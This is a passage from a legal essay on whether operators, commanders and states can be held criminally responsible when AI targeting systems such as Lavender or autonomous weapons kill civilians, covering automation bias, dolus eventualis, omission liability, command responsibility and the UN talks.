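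Investigators have already blamed bias for civilian deaths in a strike where no AI was choosing the target. In 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. According to the Lieber Institute's *Through the Drone Looking Glass*, an Air Force investigation attributed the strike to "execution errors" and "confirmation bias", the tendency to see what one expects to see. The investigation concluded that the people involved, who had eight hours of drone video, had broken no law.

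### Lavender and the twenty seconds

The Israeli military has used Lavender, a system for marking suspected combatants, in Gaza. In her 2025 essay, Bo quotes a *+972 Magazine* report in which a source described the staff as often no more than a "rubber stamp". The source reported normally spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

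Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing the *Washington Post*, they write that how Lavender was used reflected the levels of confidence human commanders would accept, in other words Israel's rules of engagement.

If the magazine's source was right, the person approving a strike knew that he had checked the target's sex but not whether the target was a fighter. He may not have been aware of a real risk that the man was a civilian if he believed that other people had vetted the list, but he almost certainly was if he had learned that the list regularly contained mistakes. His knowledge of the criteria would also matter. Bo gives the example that regularly changing one's phone number can, together with other indicators, lead such a system to classify a person as a combatant. An operator who knew this could easily think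 of civilians who change their numbers.

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) cite Lavender and Gospel, another Israeli targeting system, as examples of mostly nominal human control. They think even specially trained operators may be unable to tell why the software made a recommendation. This supports Bo's pessimism about the operators.

The version that Kahn and colleagues prefer is more favorable to operators but could be worse for their superiors. A commander who decides to act on recommendations that the software rates at 80% confidence has considered that they may be wrong and decided how much doubt to accept. He cannot plead automation bias, because he did not mistake the output for a certainty. If the rating measures the chance that a target is a combatant, he is close to the person Bo's standard describes, who knowingly accepts the risk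 of killing civilians. The analyst who applies his threshold may never think about that risk.

### Mistaken trust as a defence

Coco concludes that an operator who fails to recognise a machine's error will usually lack the knowledge and intent that the ICC Statute requires, because the operator believes the target is military. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact can exclude guilt if it negates the mental element. Coco cites Bo's 2021 article, among other works, for this defence.

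An operator who honestly but mistakenly trusted the machine lacks the required knowledge, even if his trust was unreasonable. A judge may infer from a belief's absurdity that the operator did not really hold it, but automation bias makes even careless trust believable. Experiments with pilots and radiologists would therefore be useful evidence for the defence.

Coco thinks the same mistake can also defeat the lower standard, because an operator who is sure of the machine foresees no risk. The mistake would not necessarily defeat a charge of negligence. A prosecutor could not easily avoid the problem by charging the separate crime of causing clearly excessive civilian harm. That crime requires the accused to have actually judged the harm excessive, and an operator who never noticed the civilians would not have done so.

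McFarland's proposal to count wilful blindness as knowledge would stretch the present Statute, but it would add hardly anyone to those whom Bo's standard already covers. A wilfully blind operator must already suspect the truth, and automation bias tends to prevent that suspicion. An operator who suspected that a supposed tank was very probably a bus and went ahead would in most cases already satisfy dolus eventualis, which requires no high probability.

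It also fits the reported practice with Lavender rather badly. An analyst who spends twenty seconds on a target because that is the routine has not avoided the truth so that he can deny knowing it later, though someone who designed the routine for that purpose might have.

### Going back to the decision to deploy

A prosecutor might look for awareness of the risk at an earlier point. Even if the operator trusted the label on the screen, somebody decided to use the system, perhaps after reading a report of its error rate. This approach works quite well for a fully autonomous weapon, because activating the weapon is the last human act before the strike. If the person who activates it knows that it misidentifies one vehicle in twenty, he knows of the risk when he acts.

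It works less well for a decision-support system. The officer who introduced the software may have read the report but did not choose the bus as a target. The operator who approved the strike on the bus may never have seen the report, and the officer's knowledge does not count as the operator's.

Bo points out that testers calculate a system's accuracy from a sample of data, and that the resulting figure will not necessarily show how the system performs in new circumstances. An officer who has read that a weapon had a 2% error rate in a desert trial may have little idea of what it will do in a city full of buses.

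Every weapon fails sometimes, and every commander knows it. If that general knowledge were enough, dolus eventualis would cover almost anyone who fired a missile and was resigned to the chance of a malfunction. Recklessness avoids this result because it requires the risk to be unjustified. Coco discusses a proposal by Jens David Ohlin, an American criminal lawyer, for a separate offence of "recklessly perpetrating an international crime". This offence may suit the decision to deploy better than dolus eventualis does. A court that preferred dolus eventualis would have to require more specific knowledge, for example that the weapon confused buses with tanks and that buses used the road.

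Coco draws much the same line between operators. The broader standard would not cover an operator who had no reason to doubt the machine, but it could cover one who had foreseen that the machine might be wrong and had reason to be more careful. Bo's claim is convincing for the first operator, particularly if the system has a good record and he approves one recommendation at a time. It is much less convincing for someone who sets the confidence threshold or keeps using the system after reading about its mistakes.

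Most operators probably fall between these two. They have heard in training that the system makes errors, but they have also watched it be right for weeks. Under a lower standard, a court would convict them only if the prosecutor could show that they still had the warning in mind when they approved the strike. This gives an army a perverse reason to keep error reports from its operators, since an operator who has never seen one is harder to convict.

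## Objections and other routes to responsibility

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2023), an international lawyer who favours the use of autonomous weapons, objects that the law already lets honest mistakes go unpunished, so it is not obvious why machines' mistakes should be more troubling. For example, a soldier who fires at a bus because he honestly takes it for a tank has committed no war crime, even if no software misled him.

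### Heller's comparison with human soldiers

Heller gives two examples of cases in which nobody is guilty, both of which Bo quotes in her 2025 reply. In one, a soldier attacks a vehicle "genuinely believing it to be an enemy tank". In the other, a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians. Heller therefore thinks a responsibility gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger than the gap when armies use only human soldiers. He expects it to be smaller because he thinks machines will misidentify fewer targets.

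The number of mistaken strikes depends on how many attacks there are as well as on the error rate. Suppose that soldiers working without software hit a bus by mistake in 2% of strikes, and that a machine does so in 1%. Over 1,000 strikes, the soldiers hit 20 buses and the machine hits 10. But if the machine finds targets so quickly that the army carries out 5,000 strikes, it hits 50. Bo makes a similar point about decision-support systems such as Lavender, whose speed and scale she thinks increase the potential for error.

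Bo also doubts that anyone can compare human and machine error rates. Statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, partly because armies keep so much secret, so there is no baseline. Human and machine errors are also hard to separate. Engineers choose the training data, a commander sets the threshold, the software produces a name and an analyst approves it. If the person named turns out to be a civilian, each of these steps contributed to the mistake in some degree. Bo borrows the term "forced error" from Jonathan Kwik, a researcher on autonomous weapons, for a human mistake that earlier faults in the system made inevitable.

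This is a good argument against comparing a machine with a soldier. It is weaker against comparing an army that uses the software with one that does not, because one could in principle count the civilians each hits by mistake without deciding whose mistake it was. Heller's question can therefore still be asked about armies, but nobody has the figures that would support his optimistic answer.

Bo also replies that the existing gap is not inevitable. She blames it partly on a legal framework aimed at intended harm and on a lack of political will. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone who took part in a strike that killed civilians can still feel blameless. The officer who estimates the casualties feels that the commander pushed him, and the commander believes he acted on good intelligence. AI adds more people whom each of them can blame.

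Bo is probably right about this, but Heller does not have to defend current law. He only has to show that it gives no special reason to object to autonomous weapons, and anyone who replies that the law treats all mistakes in war too leniently more or less concedes this.

The objection is weaker against her argument about intent. Heller excuses the soldier who fired the faulty missile only if he did not suspect it might malfunction, but the operator Bo wants to convict did suspect that the weapon might. Heller's comparison applies to operators who trusted the machine completely, and Bo agrees that even her wider standard would not cover them.

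### No prosecutions, and some analogies

When Bo wrote her reply in May 2025, there had been no prosecutions that could settle these questions. Scharf and Bazzy proposed new forms of liability in 2026, but they still had to argue from older cases such as Katanga, which concerned a militia's attack on a village.

The closest analogies come from transport. Bo cites aviation research which found that pilots remained responsible even as automated systems took over control of the aircraft. Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, describes a 2019 crash near Los Angeles in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove through a red light and killed two people in another car. The driver, the first person in the United States to be prosecuted for a fatal crash of this kind, was convicted and received probation. The automation seems to have made no difference to the driver's guilt, because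 Tesla requires drivers to stay alert.

These cases suggest that courts may blame whoever was nearest to the controls rather than leave a gap in responsibility. Bo worries about this too. But road-traffic offences often require only negligence, so a conviction for carelessly supervising a car is weak evidence of how courts would treat a crime that requires intent.

### Whether the operator attacked anyone

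Before a court considers what the operator was thinking, it has to find that he did something the law prohibits. If a software fault made the weapon choose the bus, the operator's lawyer could argue that the machine attacked the bus and the operator merely switched it on. Bo cites Gaeta for the view that it is unclear whether such a strike is the user's act. Gaeta raises the question but answers firmly that the user always performs the act.

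She separates the act from its circumstances. The act is directing an attack, and the operator does that when he uses the weapon. It is a circumstance that the attack fell on civilians, and a fault in the weapon affects only that. The same is true of ordinary weapons. If a missile veers off course and hits a bus, nobody doubts that the soldier who fired it launched an attack.

Gaeta also rejects the idea that the machine could itself act. Gabriel Hallevy, who has argued for the criminal liability of AI, counts any movement of a machine as an act, even when a person steers it by remote control. The traditional theory of criminal law requires an act to be a willed bodily movement, which rules machines out, and Gaeta concludes that even a very autonomous weapon is legally a tool.

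Gaeta argues that "directing" in the phrase "directing attacks against" cannot mean "aiming at", because the Elements of Crimes would then have little reason to list the attack and its civilian object separately. If she is right, the physical part of the crime is complete once the weapon attacks the bus. Her reading helps Bo, because the phrase is otherwise hard to apply to a man who was trying to hit a tank.

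Gaeta is no more optimistic than Bo about the mental element. She thinks the ICC's rules require intent as to both the attack and its civilian object. Quoting Bo's 2021 article, she says that as a result either "intentionality" includes at least the most serious forms of risk-taking, or most indiscriminate attacks are not crimes under the Statute. But she adds that a strike the military calls "unintended" may still be intended in law, for instance if the user knew the weapon had made the same mistake before.

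Gaeta's answer works best for the person who launches the weapon. Suppose one officer activates it in the morning and another takes over the console at noon. The weapon selects the bus at one o'clock, and the second officer watches and does nothing. He has not launched an attack, however broadly one defines "attack", so a prosecutor would have to charge him with failing to stop one.

### Failing to stop the weapon

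Bo has worked since 2020 on this possibility, which lawyers call commission by omission. A person commits a crime in this way by failing to prevent a harm that he had a legal duty, and the ability, to prevent. The Asser Institute (2023), summarizing an article Bo published that year, gives the example of someone who watches another person drown when a rescue would have been easy. A lifeguard is a clearer example, because in many countries a passer-by has no duty to help.

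The law of war already imposes duties to act to protect civilians. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify its targets, and requires an attack to be suspended if the target turns out to be protected. Bo argued in 2022 that the duty to suspend extends to people who carry out attacks, and so arguably to the operator of an autonomous weapon, though she conceded that monitoring an attack is not quite the same as carrying it out. Most states' military manuals impose these duties on individuals.

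The ability to intervene is a separate condition and may be harder to satisfy. If the weapon fires two seconds after it selects the bus and the operator needs five to recognise what it has selected, he cannot be guilty of failing to stop it, even if he has a formal power to abort. In her 2020 post, Bo quotes Marco Sassòli and Anne Quintin, who argue that the deciding factors are the "practical possibility" of taking precautions and knowledge of the risks.

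Whether a court can use this route depends on the treaty. Article 86 of Additional Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches that result from a failure to act despite a duty to do so, and most national legal systems also accept commission by omission. The ICC Statute has no general clause of this kind. Its drafters considered one but deleted it, and scholars disagree about what the deletion implies.

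Commission by omission seems to apply only to crimes defined by a result, which causes a further problem at the ICC. Under Additional Protocol I, the crime includes death or serious injury, so a prosecutor can argue that the operator let the passengers die. Under the ICC Statute, the crime consists of directing an attack, and it is hard to say that an operator directed an attack by doing nothing. Because the ICC's crime does not require harm, it is broader for people who launch weapons but probably narrower for people who fail to stop them.

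If a court did accept the omission, it would judge the operator's state of mind while he could still have intervened, not at launch, when he may have had every reason to think the target was a tank. The table assumes that he had 20 seconds to abort and did nothing, and that the passengers died.

| What happens in the 20 seconds | Additional Protocol I | ICC Statute, as read in Bemba |
|---|---|---|
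| The video shows passengers, and he realises that the weapon is about to hit a bus | Guilty | Guilty, if the court accepts omissions |
| The picture is blurred, and he thinks it may be a bus and accepts that | Guilty | Not guilty |
| He never looks at the video, because the weapon has always been right | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The first row shows the advantage of Bo's route. An operator who was innocent at the launch can become guilty 20 seconds later, and the video may be good evidence of what he knew. Bo suggested in 2020 that intent and causation are easier to assess for omissions than for acts that pass through an autonomous process. That seems right for a case like this one.

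But the route does not lower the mental standard. In the third row, the operator has breached his duty to verify the target but still lacks the awareness that even dolus eventualis requires. Knut Dörmann, whom Bo cites, holds that failing to suspend an attack is a war crime under the ICC Statute only to the extent that it shows an intention to attack civilians. Many operators will probably fall in the third row because of automation bias, since a person who trusts the weapon has little reason to study the picture.

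### Commanders and "digital subordinates"

Command responsibility might avoid this problem because it requires a less demanding mental state. Under Article 28 of the ICC Statute, a military commander can be guilty of crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew, or should have known, about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is close to negligence. Some writers have therefore proposed treating the weapon as the subordinate and the person in charge of it as its commander.

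Spadaro rejects this in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023). The ICC judges in Bemba listed signs of effective control, such as the power to promote, discipline or remove members of a force, and most of these make sense only for people. A commander must also punish crimes or refer them to the authorities, and he can do neither with a machine. He can reprogram it or switch it off, but Spadaro does not think that amounts to punishment.

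Spadaro's more important argument is that a commander answers for crimes his subordinates commit, and a machine cannot commit a crime because it cannot have the required state of mind. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias reply that the physical part of the crime should be enough to make the commander liable. They point out that a commander may still be liable when his subordinate has a personal excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. Spadaro answers that such excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind.

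The same argument applies to the commander of a human operator. If the operator honestly believed the bus was a tank, he committed no war crime, so there is no crime for which his commander could be held responsible, however careless the commander was. But if dolus eventualis were enough to convict the operator, a commander who merely should have known what the operator was doing could be convicted too.

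Spadaro thinks the legal position changes after a first malfunction. The operator and the commander are then on notice, and the commander may have to withdraw the weapon until it is fixed. She still thinks the operator commits a crime the next time only with the required state of mind. One earlier malfunction would hardly make another virtually certain, which is the standard at the ICC.

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to recognise AI systems as "digital subordinates", though their proposal concerns decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons. A commander would have to monitor the software in use and "train" it by making sure it was properly designed, tested and updated. The duty to discipline would apply to the humans behind the software. Developers, procurement officers and operators could all count as commanders. Scharf and Bazzy think judges could bring this about without a new treaty.

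The proposal would at least remove the army's incentive to keep error reports from its own people, because ignorance is a much weaker defence for someone who should have known.

Treating AI as a digital subordinate does not answer Spadaro's argument, though. Scharf and Bazzy accept that AI lacks agency and intent, so their digital subordinate cannot commit the crime for which the commander is supposed to answer. The commander of a unit that uses decision-support software also already has human subordinates, including the analyst who approves the bus as a target. Calling the software a subordinate too does not supply the guilty mind that the analyst lacked.

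The lower standard would also not cover many of the people they have in mind. As Spadaro notes, "should have known" applies to military commanders, while a civilian superior must have consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes. A civilian programmer would presumably face the stricter test.

Scharf and Bazzy also suggest treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the humans as its accessories. They rely on the case of Katanga, whom the ICC convicted as an accessory because he knowingly contributed to the crimes of an armed group acting with a common criminal purpose. But when software mistakes a bus for a tank, neither the software nor the army using it has such a purpose.

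### What a state can be made to answer for

A state can be responsible without proof that any individual had a guilty mind. Soldiers are organs of the state, so Gaeta thinks it beyond question that their attacks are the state's acts, whatever went wrong inside the weapon. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I provides for compensation where the case demands it. But there must still be a breach, and Pacholska (2022) argues in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, as Jain does, that an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach. She imagines villagers who flee towards a military base at night, carrying machetes for protection. The base's defence system flags them as a threat, human sentries agree, and the commander orders it to fire. On her view, the state owes nothing if he took every feasible precaution, whereas Gaeta would probably find a breach. Enforcement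 is also weak. Zigane writes in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that any state may invoke another's responsibility for such violations, but that alliances and the arms trade make states reluctant to do so. Compensation, even when paid in full, also does not identify or punish any individual.

### The UN talks

In 2020 Bo proposed a treaty duty to keep meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. The duty would have to consist of specific obligations on individuals, and the state would have to give them the means to fulfil these. An operator would then have a clear duty to stop an unlawful attack and a real ability to do so, so it would be fair to blame him if he failed.

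States have discussed autonomous weapons for years in a UN group of governmental experts. In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles but could not agree on a definition of the weapons. One principle requires accountability to "be ensured in accordance with applicable international law". This does little to close a gap in that law, because a court that acquits an operator for lack of intent is also applying the law. Under another principle, the weapons should not be treated as if they were human, which makes it harder to argue that they are subordinates.

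The group's 2022 report affirms the existing rules that states are responsible for wrongful acts involving these weapons and that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with the law of war. Spadaro found in 2023 that states seemed to agree on keeping the weapons within a human chain of command, but not on how much control humans should have or what form it should take. In July 2026, after a decade of UN efforts towards a legal instrument, Zigane still described weapons that use AI as not expressly governed by the law of war.

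The treaty duty that Bo's proposal depends on therefore did not exist by mid-2026. Even if states adopted it, they would have to amend the ICC Statute to be sure that the court could punish omissions, and the prosecutor would still have to prove intent. But even without a treaty, an army can give its operators a working abort button, enough time to use it and a standing order to do so. In the many countries whose criminal law already recognises commission by omission, an operator who then watched the weapon attack a bus could not claim that he had no duty or no means to stop it.
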